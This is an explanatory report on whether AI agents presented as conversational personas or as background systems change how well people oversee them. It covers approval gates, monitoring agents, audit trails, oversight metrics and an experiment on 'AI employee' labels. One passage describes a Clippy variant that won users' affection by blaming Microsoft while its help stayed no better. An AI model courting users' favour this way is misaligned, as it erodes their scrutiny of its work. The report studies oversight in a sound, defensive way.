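# AI agents as conversational personas or background systems: effects on human oversight

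## What separates an agent you talk to from one that works in the background?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out several steps and changes things such as files, accounts or messages, with limited direction from a person. Software that finds a bill, writes to the company to dispute it and records the refund is an agent, while a chatbot that only explains how to dispute the bill is not. Because an agent acts, its users need a way to find out what it did and correct its mistakes. How they can do this depends partly on whether they talk to the agent or it works in the background.

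An agent can take one of two broad forms. An *interlocutor design* presents the agent as a conversational partner, usually with a *persona*, meaning the name, voice, first-person speech, personality or job role given to an agent. A persona can lead people to anthropomorphize the agent, or attribute human qualities such as intention, understanding or feeling to it. An *infrastructure design* builds the agent into the background of a task, so that people work with its results, displays and controls rather than a character. Designers have disagreed about the two forms for decades; the computer scientists Ben Shneiderman and Pattie Maes debated an early version of the question in 1997.

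Whether an agent converses or works in the background depends on how the system around the language model is set up, not on the model itself. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, treat an agent as a configured system with four parts: the model, the "harness" of software around it, the environment in which it acts, and the user or institution that delegates authority to it. The harness includes the agent's instructions, memory, permissions and on-screen controls for the user. A company can therefore ship the same model as a conversational assistant, as a column of status marks in an accounting program, or as both.

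### Presentation and timing are separate choices

The usual contrast between an agent you talk to and one that works in the background combines two separate design decisions, presentation (whether the agent appears as a character) and timing (whether it waits for the person between steps or works alone and makes contact only now and then). Real products exist in all four combinations. The two decisions are easy to mistake for one because interlocutor designs tend to pair a character with turn-taking, while infrastructure designs tend to pair a plain display with background work.

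| | Turn by turn | In the background, with occasional contact |
|---|---|---|
| **With a persona** | A chat character from Meta's AI Studio | OpenAI's Dots, Meta's Muse, xAI's Grok Bot |
| **Without a persona** | Mistral AI's Work, at the steps that need approval | Spellcheck |

AI Studio is a Meta tool for building chat characters. Meta's *AI Studio Handbook* (2024) advises creators to give each character a name and a tagline of one to five words. One example is Scribble, a character that knows about drawing. Scribble has only a persona and turn-taking, and it is not strictly an agent because a conversation about drawing doesn't change any files or accounts.

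Work, from the French company Mistral AI, does take actions, and its name describes a kind of task rather than a character. Mistral AI's documentation page *Safety and approvals* describes how Work stops before running a function that needs approval, such as one that sends an email. The user can allow the function once, allow it for the rest of the session, or decline. A user who allows many functions in advance moves Work toward the right-hand column of the table without changing how it looks.

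Spellcheck is the most familiar example of background help. It marks words that may be misspelled while the writer is thinking about the sentence, and the writer can fix or ignore them. It has no name and doesn't start conversations. Like Scribble, it is not quite an agent. Autocorrect is a little closer to one because it changes the text.

Persona and timing are both matters of degree. ChatGPT users can pick a personality that shapes the style of its responses, according to OpenAI's help center, so the amount of persona can vary while the timing stays the same. Timing can also fall between conversation and work out of sight. In its launch report, Android Authority described ChatGPT Work, an OpenAI agent for long assignments, as working for hours while the user can follow its progress, answer its questions, change its direction and approve certain actions.

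How much an agent is permitted to do is a separate variable from timing, but the two are easy to confuse. Zhu and Cai distinguish "delegated authority" from "temporal persistence." Authority ranges from making recommendations, through taking reversible actions with approval, to changing things directly. Persistence is whether goals, memory and credentials survive from one step or session to the next. An agent that only answers in turn can hold the password to a production database, while one that runs all night may have read-only access. If a background agent does more damage than a chat agent in a comparison, broader permissions may be the whole explanation.

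### Personal agents in late 2026

The products that have drawn the most attention in 2026 have a persona and also work in the background (top right cell of the table).

OpenAI launched Dots on September 29, 2026, and its launch page, *Introducing dots*, describes them as "always-on agents." *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that each dot appears as a colorful, fuzzy character that the user can name and can message through ChatGPT, Slack or Microsoft Teams. Each dot has its own cloud computer and browser, and keeps working when nobody is chatting with it. In one demonstration, a dot detected that its user was working through dinner, checked the calendar and suggested two delivery options with prices. After the user picked one, the dot waited for approval before placing the order.

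The controls on Dots also separate looking from acting. Keverenge wrote that a dot uses read-only tools when it searches, unprompted, for ways to help. Custom Rules let the user require approval for particular actions or block them, and the Activity View screen lets the user watch work in progress and redirect it. By December 2, OpenAI had opened Dots to its Plus, Pro and Business plans worldwide and switched them on by default for Enterprise customers, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. That page describes a dot that finds a recently bought television on sale for $300 less, checks the store's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. Ortiz (2026) reported in *Dots opens up* that US subscribers on the Plus plan were gaining a Wallet feature that completes purchases inside ChatGPT with the user's approval.

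Meta's Muse appeared three weeks before Dots and has a lighter persona, consisting of a name and a chat. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) compares talking to it with messaging another person, but Muse keeps working on longer tasks after the user closes the app. It works on its own computer in Meta's cloud, through a built-in browser that the user can see, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). It comes back to the user when something changes or when it needs approval, for instance before it sends an email or makes a purchase. Users choose which apps it can access and whether it can only read their mail or also send it. A second agent, the Sentinel, has no conversational role. It runs on the same cloud computer but separately from Muse, whose actions cannot reach the internet without the Sentinel's approval. Muse also shows the user an audit trail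 of everything it has done and plans to do.

xAI's Grok Bot shows most clearly that persona and timing come apart, because its rules change with the timing while the named bot stays the same. The product's documentation, xAI's *Approvals, security, and privacy*, last updated on November 23, 2026, explains that an automated check called Auto Review examines each action before the bot takes it. Most actions then run on their own. When one needs the user's consent, a card appears in the chat with the proposed operation and its inputs. If the work began with a chat message, the card waits for as long as the user takes. If it began with a scheduled routine or an incoming message, the card expires after 30 minutes and the bot does not act. Email works in a similar way. A message that the user asks for in chat goes out once Auto Review allows it, while one that arises from background work stays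 a draft until the user presses Send.

The three products differ most in how they handle payment. OpenAI and Meta both say the user approves a purchase before it is made. On Grok Bot, a saved bank card is filled in at checkout without separate approval each time, and xAI advises people who want to approve every payment not to save the card.

Grok Bot also shows how a persona can suggest a structure that the system does not have. A user can keep several named bots, but they all share one cloud computer, including its files and logged-in browser sessions. The user might assume that the travel bot cannot access what the accounts bot has open, and xAI warns users not to treat separate bots as a security boundary.

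*Avatar Intelligence* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a position paper on personal agents, places all three products in a transition between two stages. In the earlier stage, "human-in-the-loop," the agent carries out long tasks but users still steer the key decisions. In the later stage, "human-on-the-loop," the agent takes over routine decisions and people step in at a few checkpoints. This seems a fair reading of the makers' descriptions, but those descriptions are most of the available evidence. As Zhu and Cai caution about such sources, a product page can establish that a control exists, but not that it works reliably or that people use it well.

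### One invoice agent in four designs

Suppose a company buys an agent to help its accounts clerk. The agent reads each supplier's invoice, finds its purchase order, compares the two, and prepares a payment. The nearest real case on record is smaller and involves billing a customer rather than paying a supplier. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026), a software vendor's blog post, relays OpenAI's account of an early tester whose dot found that he had forgotten to invoice a publication, prepared the invoice, and sent it after he approved.

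The agent has the same permissions in every version, so differences in authority don't affect the comparison. It may prepare payments, but only the clerk can release them to the bank, in one batch on Friday. One day, 48 invoices arrive. The agent finds a matching order for 46 of them but cannot resolve the other two. In the versions with a persona, the agent is named Nora.

| Design | What the clerk sees | When the agent asks | What the clerk can change |
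|---|---|---|---|
| **Persona, turn by turn** | A chat message from Nora with the order number and the amount | Before it prepares each payment | The order, the amount or the decision, by replying in words |
| **No persona, turn by turn** | Invoice and order side by side, with matching figures highlighted | Before it prepares each payment, through Accept and Reject buttons | The same things, by editing the fields |
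| **Persona, background** | One message from Nora the next morning: 46 payments ready, two invoices unclear | Only about the two unclear invoices | The two answers, any payment the clerk tells Nora to redo, and Nora's instructions for later nights |
| **No persona, background** | A list in the accounting program, with 46 rows marked "matched" and two marked "check" | It sends no message; the two marks wait in the list | Any row, by opening it, and the matching rules in the settings |

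One of the 46 could contain an error. Suppose a furniture supplier, worried about a late payment, bills the company a second time, under a new invoice number, for chairs it delivered in March. The company has already paid for those chairs, and in June it ordered more of them at the same price, $4,800. The agent matches the second invoice to the June order because the supplier, item and amount all agree. No warning appears. An error like this, which causes no visible failure and which a person finds only by looking, is a *silent defect*. A person could find this one by checking the dates, because the invoice lists a March delivery and the order was placed in June.

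In the turn-by-turn versions, the agent asks the clerk about this match as one of 48 questions. In the background versions, the agent doesn't ask about it because it did not classify the match as unclear, so the clerk sees it only as part of a total or as a row marked "matched." Timing therefore changes how many occasions the clerk has to look, but it does not determine how carefully the clerk looks each time. Forty-eight questions in a day may each get less thought than two would, and a clerk who opens a few "matched" rows at random every morning may do better than one who clicks Accept 48 times.

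The persona changes who seems to be presenting the match, and perhaps how much the clerk trusts it, but it doesn't remove the dates from the screen. In the table, the side-by-side display includes the dates and Nora's chat message doesn't, which gives the plain design an advantage unrelated to persona, since either design could show or hide them. An experiment comparing these two versions couldn't separate the effect of the persona from the effect of the dates. A fair test of persona would give both groups the same information at the same moments and vary only the name and manner of speech. A fair test of timing would keep Nora in both versions.

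### What oversight consists of and how to measure it

Oversight here means being able to notice what an agent did, correct it, and take responsibility for it. A design can support one of these abilities but not another. A complete log that the clerk can open only after the bank has sent the money helps the clerk notice a mistake but does little to help correct it. A stop button doesn't help a clerk who doesn't know anything is wrong. Zhu and Cai warn more generally against "treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control."

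Noticing errors is the simplest to measure. A researcher plants a known number of wrong matches among correct ones and counts how many the clerk catches. The researcher must also count the correct matches the clerk rejects, because a clerk who rejected everything would catch every error but block every valid payment.

For correction the measure is the share of interventions that succeed, meaning that the clerk stops the wrong action in time or reverses its effects. The two shares multiply. If an agent makes *E* errors, the clerk notices a share *n* of them, and a share *c* of the attempts to fix those succeed, then the number of errors left standing is

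*E* × (1 − *n* × *c*).

Suppose there are 20 planted errors, and the clerk notices 12 and fixes 9 of those. Then *n*, the share of errors noticed, is 0.6, and *c*, the share of noticed errors that are fixed, is 0.75. Of the 11 errors that remain, 8 would remain even with perfect correction tools, because the clerk didn't notice them. People see fewer of a background agent's errors, so *n* is likely to be the main concern for those agents.

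Three terms from research on people and automation help explain why *n* falls short of 1. *Overreliance* means accepting an AI system's output or action when it is wrong. The term describes an outcome, so a clerk who releases the second payment for the March chairs has overrelied on the agent, whatever the reason. Overreliance differs from trust, because a clerk can trust an agent a great deal and be right to do so.

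One of the causes is *automation bias*, the tendency to let an automated system's output replace one's own checking. Researchers usually distinguish errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it, from errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the system raised no alarm. The clerk who accepts the match with both dates on the screen makes an error of commission, while the clerk who never opens the row because it lacks a "check" mark makes an error of omission. Turn-by-turn designs create more opportunities for errors of commission, and background designs create more for errors of omission.

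*Situation awareness* is a person's working knowledge of what is happening in a process. The standard account, which grew out of studies of pilots, has three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean together, and anticipating what will happen next. For the clerk, this means seeing the March delivery date, realizing that the company has already paid for that delivery, and foreseeing that when the real invoice for the June order arrives, that order will already be used up. A clerk who used to match invoices by hand probably remembers the chairs, but one who has read only morning summaries for half a year may not, and so may see the date without realizing what it means.

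Responsibility is harder to measure. One method is to describe a wrong payment to the people involved and ask them to divide responsibility among the clerk, the clerk's manager, the company, the maker of the software and the agent itself. No person or organization has accepted the share they give to the agent. Another method is to look in the records for a named person who authorized the payment and had the facts needed to judge it. The two methods can give different results. The clerk's name is on the Friday release in all four designs, including the two in which the clerk may never have seen the match. The agent can also affect people who have delegated nothing to it and operate none of its controls, such as a supplier whose correct invoice it rejects. Zhu and Cai argue that people in that position need their own channels for notice, challenge and remedy.

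Recent proposals for scoring agents explicitly count the effort that oversight takes, which is separate from whether the oversight succeeds. Wu and colleagues propose an Agentic Oversight Index, *AOI* = *U* − *λP*. *U* is the value the agent delivers minus its running costs, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. *P* is the burden of oversight on the human, which can include the number of interventions, the time spent supervising and the "accountability load." The weight *λ* sets how heavily that burden counts. For example, two companies might use invoice agents that both score *U* = 0.6, with *λ* at 0.5. The clerk at the first company opens every match, so *P* is 0.4, while the clerk at the second releases the batch unread, so *P* is 0.1. The first agent scores 0.40 and the second 0.55.

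That ordering is reasonable for a measure of burden, since supervision takes time and an agent that needs less of it for the same results is better. Wu and colleagues also want users to keep the authority to revise goals and withdraw delegation at every stage. But the index treats accountability as a burden and doesn't count the errors a person caught or the corrections that worked. Mistakes can lower the score only through *U*, and a mistake such as a duplicate payment won't reduce anyone's estimate of *U* until somebody finds it.

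## What have designers argued for each approach?

Mark Weiser, head of the computer science laboratory at the research center Xerox PARC, gave a talk in 1992 titled *Does Ubiquitous Computing Need Interface Agents?* His answer was mostly no. He described an interface agent as a program that people talk to, that watches them to learn their needs, and that behaves like a good butler. He instead wanted computers that people would stop noticing.

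Weiser used the example of a pilot about to hit another plane. An agent would act like a co-pilot and call out "collision, collision, go right and down." Weiser preferred a cockpit that would show the surrounding airspace in the background at all times, so that the pilot would no more fly into another aircraft "than you would try to walk through a wall."

Weiser held that the most powerful technologies recede from attention and leave people free to act. A driver, for example, never thinks about the 20 to 30 electric motors in a car. A computer that people must talk to stays in the foreground. He also doubted that people know what they want clearly enough to delegate it to an assistant, since they mostly muddle through and never do exactly the same thing twice. In a later essay, *The World is not a Desktop*, he asked why a computer should resemble a human being when airplanes don't resemble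 birds.

Weiser's argument is easy to apply too broadly because "invisible" can mean two things. In his cockpit example, the instruments recede, but the pilot sees more of the sky and still flies the plane. When an agent prepares payments overnight, the work itself is out of sight. The cockpit example therefore supports displays that keep a person informed, but not unattended work. Weiser saw part of the difficulty and listed "a good butler is also invisible" among the possible problems with his view. He also granted that an agent might be the better model for filtering information.

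He presented no test of either cockpit. Airliners have since adopted both ideas. They display nearby traffic, and their collision-avoidance system speaks commands such as "Climb, climb" in case the pilot hasn't noticed what the display shows.

### Shneiderman and Maes

Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab debated the question at two conferences in early 1997. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts. Shneiderman spoke for *direct manipulation*, a term he had coined in 1982. He gave its three principles in *Direct Manipulation for Comprehensible, Predictable and Controllable User Interfaces*:

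1. The objects and actions of interest stay on display continuously.
2. People act physically, or press labeled buttons, instead of typing commands in a complex syntax.
3. Operations are rapid, incremental and reversible, and their effects are visible immediately.

Dragging a file into a folder meets all three criteria for direct manipulation because the file is visible on the screen, the user moves it by hand, and dragging it back undoes the move. Shneiderman was mainly concerned with responsibility. He argued that people who can see and control what is happening will accept responsibility for the result, but that designers of agents rarely let users monitor an agent's performance and usually avoid asking who is responsible for its failures.

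In Shneiderman's best demonstration, his group plotted about 4,700 young offenders on one screen, by age and by the number of days officials had taken to decide on a treatment plan. Far more cases than the agency had expected exceeded the 25-day limit. The researchers also noticed some odd lines in the plot, which they first took for a software bug. Clicking on the points showed that police had brought these young people in on the same day, in the same county, for narcotics possession. Shneiderman doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate such patterns.

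The same technique could expose the duplicate invoice for the March chairs. If the accounting program plotted all 48 invoices by the number of days from order to delivery, the duplicate would appear about three months below zero, because the delivery came before the order. But somebody would have to think of comparing those two dates.

Maes argued that past some point people have too much to keep track of and have to delegate, though she didn't dispute the value of good displays. The web changed constantly and had no orderly structure to plot, most new users had no training, and the number of things they had to keep track of kept growing. People also don't want to do some jobs themselves, and Maes would not repair her own car even if it had a perfect interface for doing so. One of her group's systems, Kasbah, let a user tell an agent to sell a used CD within two months, starting at $12 and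 going no lower than $9. The agent then negotiated with other people or their agents while the user did something else.

Maes was closer to Shneiderman on human-like form than their billing as opponents suggested. She called it a misconception that agents are necessarily personified. She said most agents didn't even use natural language, and the most successful so far were "pretty much invisible." Firefly, an entertainment recommender from her group, monitored people's preferences and made unprompted suggestions without what she called a "little cute character on the screen."

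Shneiderman objected that human-like representations deceive users, make them anxious and undermine their sense of responsibility. These objections apply only to agents with personas, but his complaint about monitoring applies to any agent that works on its own.

By the end, the two agreed on much. Maes said that agents complement direct manipulation, and that users must be able to understand an agent and bypass it. Shneiderman conceded "half a point." He said adaptive software could be useful "below the table," as in a car engine that adjusts to the temperature, as long as what the user sees stays predictable.

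Maes and Shneiderman were less settled on responsibility. In her written statement in *Intelligent Software Agents vs. User-Controlled Direct Manipulation* (Maes, Shneiderman and Miller, 1997), Maes looked forward to people no longer "taking responsibility for every move the computer makes." In the debate, she said people should take responsibility for their agents, and she saw no problem with this that ordinary software didn't already have. Responsibility looked harder to assign when a colleague used Shneiderman's camera to photograph the debate and the autofocus locked onto a poster behind the speakers, ruining almost every picture. Shneiderman took part of the blame for giving poor instructions, and thought the photographer and the manufacturer might share it.

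Maes also limited her claim. When asked about cockpits and medical systems, she said she worked on problems where an error "is not very costly," such as suggesting the wrong web page, because it would be very hard to build agents that are always right. An agent that prepares payments to suppliers falls outside that limit. Her argument that people are overloaded still applies to the accounts clerk, but it doesn't show that the clerk can safely stop checking the payments.

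Neither side had much evidence about supervising agents. Shneiderman could cite studies in which people found homes and films faster with sliders than with natural-language queries, but those people were searching well-organized databases themselves. The conference's press release, *Software Agents Hotly Debated at Conference on Computers and Human Factors* (1997), acknowledged that successful agents were "very rare."

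### Clippy, the Office Assistant

Microsoft meanwhile brought a persona to a mass audience. Office 97 included the Office Assistant, an animated character that answered typed questions, offered tips and delivered routine messages. Its default form was a paper clip named Clippit, better known as Clippy. In the memoir chapter *042. Clippy, The F\*cking Clown*, Steven Sinofsky, who worked on Office at the time, explains that most workplaces had one "guru" whom colleagues asked for help with the software. His team tried to make the Assistant fill that role.

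Microsoft's Office Assistant, known as Clippy, became a famous failure. In *Lumiere Project*, an account of the Microsoft research behind it, Horvitz writes that a simple set of rules decided when the character offered tips, and that the statistical models of what users needed ran only when someone asked for help. His account contradicts a common explanation for the failure, that an overambitious artificial intelligence kept misreading people. Horvitz's team had worried that unrequested tips would distract people, and its own prototype had a slider for fewer or more interruptions and a help window that closed by itself. Sinofsky is more critical of the research, and writes that the technology "proved inadequate" for a product with so many commands. Both men have reputations at stake, but the error Sinofsky calls "the mistake" was also a crude trigger: when a user typed "Dear" and a name and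 pressed return, the Assistant offered to help write a letter. Clifford Nass, a Stanford researcher whose work on how people treat computers had influenced the design, adds in *How I Made Clippy Lovable* that it repeated the offer however many times the user had refused.

Microsoft did test Clippy on real users. Its designer, Kevan Atteberry, told Vice that focus groups spent six months narrowing down about 250 characters and found the paper clip the most trustworthy and engaging. Sinofsky also remembers frequent praise in testing. These results probably differed from Clippy's later reception because a test session is too short to show how people react to repeated offers of help.

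One experiment gave evidence against the broad conclusion that nobody wants unsolicited help from a character. In *Be Quiet?*, Xiao, Catrambone and Stasko had 49 students edit a document with an unfamiliar program. Some used a printed manual. Others had a talking face on the screen that answered spoken questions, and for 15 of them the face also volunteered suggestions. A hidden experimenter supplied the advice, so it was relevant and well timed. Twelve of the 15 liked the suggestions. Of the 18 whose assistant only answered questions, four thought they would want it to volunteer suggestions. All the students who had an assistant knew Clippy and had very negative opinions of it, which may be why most of the 18 didn't expect to want suggestions.

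However, the face didn't make users faster. Editing took an average of 874 seconds with suggestions, 869 with answers only and 805 with the manual, differences that could be due to chance. Because no group received the suggestions without a face, the experiment can't separate the effect of the face from that of the suggestions.

Nass's own test is more worrying for oversight. He built a version of Clippy that asked whether its answer had helped. If the user clicked "no," it blamed Microsoft, opened a complaint e-mail and urged the user to write something tougher. Nass reports that the 25 people who tried it loved it, though the help was no better. He describes no comparison group, so this is closer to a demonstration than an experiment. But it suggests that people can come to like a character more because of how it treats them, even when its help hasn't improved.

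Microsoft turned Clippy off by default in Office XP, officially because the new version was so easy to use that nobody needed him (Microsoft, 2001). The company dropped the character altogether with Office 2007, according to BGR's *What Happened To Clippy?*. A student thesis described in The Harvard Crimson's *What Not to Do With a Paper Clip* blamed both the concept and its execution, but also found users who thought Clippy helpful. The evidence best supports a narrow lesson, that software should not keep making badly timed offers that ignore users' refusals. Horvitz (1999) proposed principles for when software should act, ask or wait.

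Designers can learn little from Clippy about agents that act on their own, because it mostly offered help and its failures were obvious. Hidden errors don't irritate users the way Clippy's interruptions did. If the only lesson a company took from Clippy was to interrupt less, its users could end up happier but catch fewer errors.

### From copilots to head-up displays

In July 2025 the software researcher Geoffrey Litt returned to Weiser's cockpit comparison in the essay *Enough AI copilots! We need AI HUDs*. A HUD, or head-up display, shows flight information such as altitude and the horizon on a transparent panel in the pilot's line of sight. Litt's everyday example is spellcheck, which he thinks of as a new sense for the writer. In a more ambitious example from programming, he had AI build a display of how his program was running instead of asking an agent to fix a bug. The display let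 him find the bug himself and spot problems he hadn't been looking for.

The second example improves on Weiser's because AI can now produce a display for a single task in an afternoon. It also adds a risk that Litt doesn't discuss. The display may contain an error, in which case it gives the person a clear but false picture.

Litt suggests that the choice between delegation and a HUD depends on the work. He notes that pilots let the autopilot hold a plane straight and level, but after a bird strike they take the controls and need excellent instruments. By analogy, he suggests that delegation may suit "routine predictable work", while experts who want extraordinary results may do better with new tools.

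Litt's rule is sensible if someone can tell in advance which work is routine. The invoice agent classed the March chairs as one of 46 ordinary matches, so under this rule the clerk would have delegated that case. A HUD would help only if it also covered routine work.

### The case for conversation

Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, defended chat on Lenny's Podcast in April 2025. "Chat is an amazing interface because it's so versatile," he said, according to Lenny Distilled, a collection of quotations from the show. He called chat universal because it is how people already talk, and argued that a more rigid interface would limit what he could express.

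The strongest evidence for conversational interfaces comes from the history of Microsoft Office. According to Sinofsky, customers often wrote in to request features that the product already had because they couldn't find them in the menus. People who asked an expert, or "guru", didn't need to know the right term. Someone could ask how to "hide the elephants" in Word, and the guru would understand that they meant the paragraph marks (¶). Unlike direct manipulation, conversation doesn't require the designer to have foreseen the action or the user to find the control for it.

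A conversational agent can also ask for clarification. An accounts clerk might write, "Pay everyone who chased us this week, except the firm that sent the broken chairs." No accounting program has a button for that request, and a form would need a field for every such exception. If two furniture suppliers had sent damaged goods, the agent could ask which one the clerk meant before preparing anything.

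Shneiderman's 1997 evidence against natural language no longer holds. He pointed out that the commercial products of the day had disappeared, but by August 2025 about 10% of the world's population used ChatGPT every week, according to its head, Nick Turley (in the transcript *Nick Turley*). That many people can evidently make requests without training. Weil's argument doesn't address whether they can check the results.

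The argument also doesn't require a persona, since people can type the same sentence into a text box with no name. Weil does go further and says people can often reason about how AI products should work as they would about another human. Reasoning this way can mislead them. For example, Grok Bots have separate names but share one computer and its logged-in accounts.

Turley thinks natural language is the right way to give instructions, but *Nick Turley on ChatGPT* quotes him as saying that the product "feels a little bit like MS-DOS," the text-only system that preceded Windows. He expects AI to generate its own visual interfaces. Amelia Wattenberger, who helped build an AI tool for searching software documentation, similarly argues in *Why Chatbots Are Not the Future* that language is good for rough direction but controls are better for fine adjustment. Her team added sliders to adapt answers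 to the reader.

Under that approach, the clerk would type the request about the chairs and get back a list of proposed payments, each with its dates and a way to remove it. The clerk wouldn't need to find a menu to make the request or ask Nora which suppliers it covered.

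## Do a persona and a conversational style change how closely people check?

Shneiderman feared that human-like agents would weaken people's sense of responsibility, and Nass showed that people can grow fond of a character whose help is no better. Neither measured whether people check a character's work less closely. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Putting AI on the Org Chart* by giving managers documents with planted errors and varying the description of who had drafted them. On average, calling the author an "AI employee" instead of an "AI tool" had no detectable effect on how many errors the managers caught. The label did seem to matter for the minority of managers whose companies already list AI agents on the organization chart.

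### The experiment with ALEX-3

Wiles and colleagues use "AI employee" to mean an agent with a standing role in an organization, including its own tasks, access to data and some authority to act. Their example closely resembles Nora. A finance department puts an agent called Heath Ledger on its workflow chart and gives it a job title and monthly performance reviews. Heath Ledger matches invoices to purchase orders and drafts a recommendation on each one, but a human manager has to sign off before the company pays.

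To learn how common such arrangements are, the researchers surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources or finance at private companies. Thirty-one percent said their leaders present AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their company lists AI agents on its organization or workflow charts. Of those who reported AI agents on charts, 31% worked at companies with more than 10,000 staff, compared with 17% of the rest.

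The experiment followed about a week later, in January 2026. Of the managers surveyed, 857 took part, and 813 passed an attention check and entered the analysis. Each had 20 minutes to review up to five documents (job descriptions for the HR managers, budget documents for the finance managers) and to mark the errors. The documents were the same for everyone in a field. Chance decided which account of their origin a manager read:

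- The manager had produced the drafts with an AI tool, which he or she had recently started using.
- ALEX-3, an AI employee, had written them. It had joined the team six months earlier as the manager's direct report and appeared on the department's organization chart.
- Alex, a human employee, had written them. Alex had also joined six months earlier as a direct report and appeared on the chart.

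The managers never talked with ALEX-3, which had no voice, face or chat window. The experiment therefore tests two parts of a persona, a name and a job role, but not conversation. It also holds timing constant, since every manager received finished drafts.

The accounts differ in more than the name, though. The manager "used" the tool but supervised ALEX-3, and the tool was new while ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months. People might check output more closely when it comes from something new to them. Human Alex had also been on the team for six months and got no less scrutiny than the tool, which counts against that explanation but doesn't exclude it.

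Wiles and colleagues scored each review with a measure called F1, which combines two shares. *Recall* is the share of planted errors that the manager caught, the same quantity as *n* in the formula for errors left standing. *Precision* is the share of the manager's flags that marked a real error. The score is

*F1* = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A manager who reviews text containing 20 errors and flags 10 passages, 7 of them correctly, has a precision of 0.70, a recall of 0.35 and an F1 of 0.47.

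Afterwards the managers said whether they wanted someone else to review the documents too, and divided 100 points of responsibility among themselves, their team, the company's leaders and the AI system. The table shows each result for the AI-tool group and the change when the author was ALEX-3.

| | All managers: AI tool | All managers: change with ALEX-3 | Firms listing AI agents: AI tool | Firms listing AI agents: change with ALEX-3 |
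|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy score (F1)** | 0.48 | −0.003 | 0.44 | −0.069 |
| **Errors caught** | 41% | −0.3 points | 37% | −7 points |
| **Asked for another review, at a possible cost** | 46% | +2 points | 50% | +22 points |
| **Responsibility given to oneself** | 59 | −1.5 | 51 | −9 |
| **Responsibility given to the AI** | 14 | +3 | 19 | +8 |

None of the changes for all managers was statistically significant by the usual standard. The closest was the three extra points of responsibility for the AI, which passes only a looser test that accepts a 10% risk of a false alarm. The experiment was still large enough to be informative about errors caught. The standard error on that measure is two points, so an average drop of more than about four points would be hard to reconcile with the data.

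On average, people in the AI-tool group missed 59% of the errors, and about three in ten of their flags were false alarms, even though they were experienced and reviewed such documents as part of their jobs. Twenty minutes is a short time to review five documents, but an accounts clerk with 48 invoices to handle in a day is also pressed for time.

Giving the agent a job title also didn't make managers see it as a colleague. Those who had read about the human Alex were 23 points more likely than the AI-tool group to recommend letting such an assistant make at least some decisions. For ALEX-3, the difference was six points, which could be chance.

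### Managers whose companies list AI agents

By contrast, managers whose firms list agents on their org charts caught about 30% of the errors when ALEX-3 was the author and 37% when the tool was. With ALEX-3, they were also far more likely to ask for another reviewer, and they assigned more responsibility to the AI and less to themselves.

Wiles and colleagues think the label "AI employee" works only where people already find it believable. A manager at a firm with no such agents can treat it as marketing, while a manager at a firm with an agent called Heath Ledger takes it as a description of how the work is organized. In an interview for Dunham's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* (2026), Wiles compared the label to naming a spreadsheet Steve. Someone who finds a mistake in a spreadsheet thinks "I made a mistake," but after hearing it called Steve often enough, they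 may conclude that Steve made it. One manager told the researchers about an agent called Kevin, and Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* quotes how the firm discusses its errors: "Kevin made a mistake. Why did Kevin make a mistake?"

This account is plausible, but it rests on small samples. Wiles and colleagues don't give the size of the subgroup in each arm of the experiment. If 23% of the 813 managers belonged to it, each arm had about 62 of them. For the accuracy score, each arm had about 55, because only 713 managers submitted a review that could be scored. The charts show 90% confidence intervals, which are narrower than the conventional 95% intervals and make the effects look more certain.

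The paper's regression tables allow the stricter check. The change in accuracy with ALEX-3 was 8.4 points worse in firms that list agents than in firms that don't, but the 95% interval for that gap runs from about 0.8 to 16 points, so the effect could be serious or close to zero. The gap in requests for another review is more clearly different from zero, at 25 points with an interval from 8 to 42. For responsibility, both intervals include zero.

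The choice of subgroup also matters, because researchers who divide a sample in several ways will sometimes find an effect in one of them by chance. The public registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), lists error detection and requests for review among its main outcomes and plans for about 260 people in each arm. It doesn't mention organization charts, and the researchers balanced the arms by field, by how often people review others' work and by their use of AI, not by whether their firm lists agents. Heil (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, a blog post on a later version of the paper, notes that the split by organization chart was not the main one the researchers had registered. The full analysis plan is not public, so readers can't tell how many splits the researchers had planned.

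Wiles and colleagues also split the results by whether people worked in the technology industry, company size, and daily use of AI, but none of these divisions reproduced the whole pattern. In firms with fewer than 1,000 employees, naming ALEX-3 as the author shifted about 5.5 points of responsibility onto the AI, but accuracy did not change. People can apparently assign more of the blame to an agent and still check it just as closely.

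Even if the subgroup effect is real, it doesn't show that putting an agent on the chart causes weaker checking, because companies chose whether to do that and the experiment randomized only the label on the documents. Managers at companies that did may have worked with named agents whose output was usually good, and learned to spend their time elsewhere. That habit would be sensible in general but harmful with these particular documents.

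### Is asking for another review a way of passing the buck?

In Fortune's *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026), Matthew Kropp of Boston Consulting Group, one of the researchers, interpreted the extra requests for review as "people sort of passing the buck." Wiles took a similar view with Dunham, describing the attitude as "it's already not my job."

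The design of the question supports a kinder reading. The researchers asked each manager twice whether they wanted a second review. They expected most managers to say yes when nothing was at stake, as about 97% of the AI-tool group did, so they had planned a second version of the question with stakes. In that version, a manager who asked for review won three tickets in the study's reward scheme if they had caught fewer than half the errors, and lost three if they had caught more than half. The average manager in the subgroup caught well under half the errors under either AI label, so asking was usually the right choice.

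The managers who read about ALEX-3 gave that answer more often. In the subgroup, the share whose decision matched their actual performance was about 17 percentage points higher with ALEX-3 than with the tool. Part of this difference arises because people who miss more errors have more reason to ask. Still, a manager who checks badly and says so does more for oversight than one who checks slightly better but approves everything.

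Whether the trade is worth it depends on the second reviewer. According to Heil, the researchers acknowledge that they don't observe the later review or the final quality of the documents. If the second reviewer catches most of what the first missed, the company loses some time. If the second reviewer also assumes somebody else has checked, the errors go through with both reviewers' approval.

The accuracy score excludes managers who flagged nothing, so it leaves out the most complete failures to check. About 12% of the managers had no scored review. That share was much the same for all three authors, so the omission probably doesn't hide a large effect.

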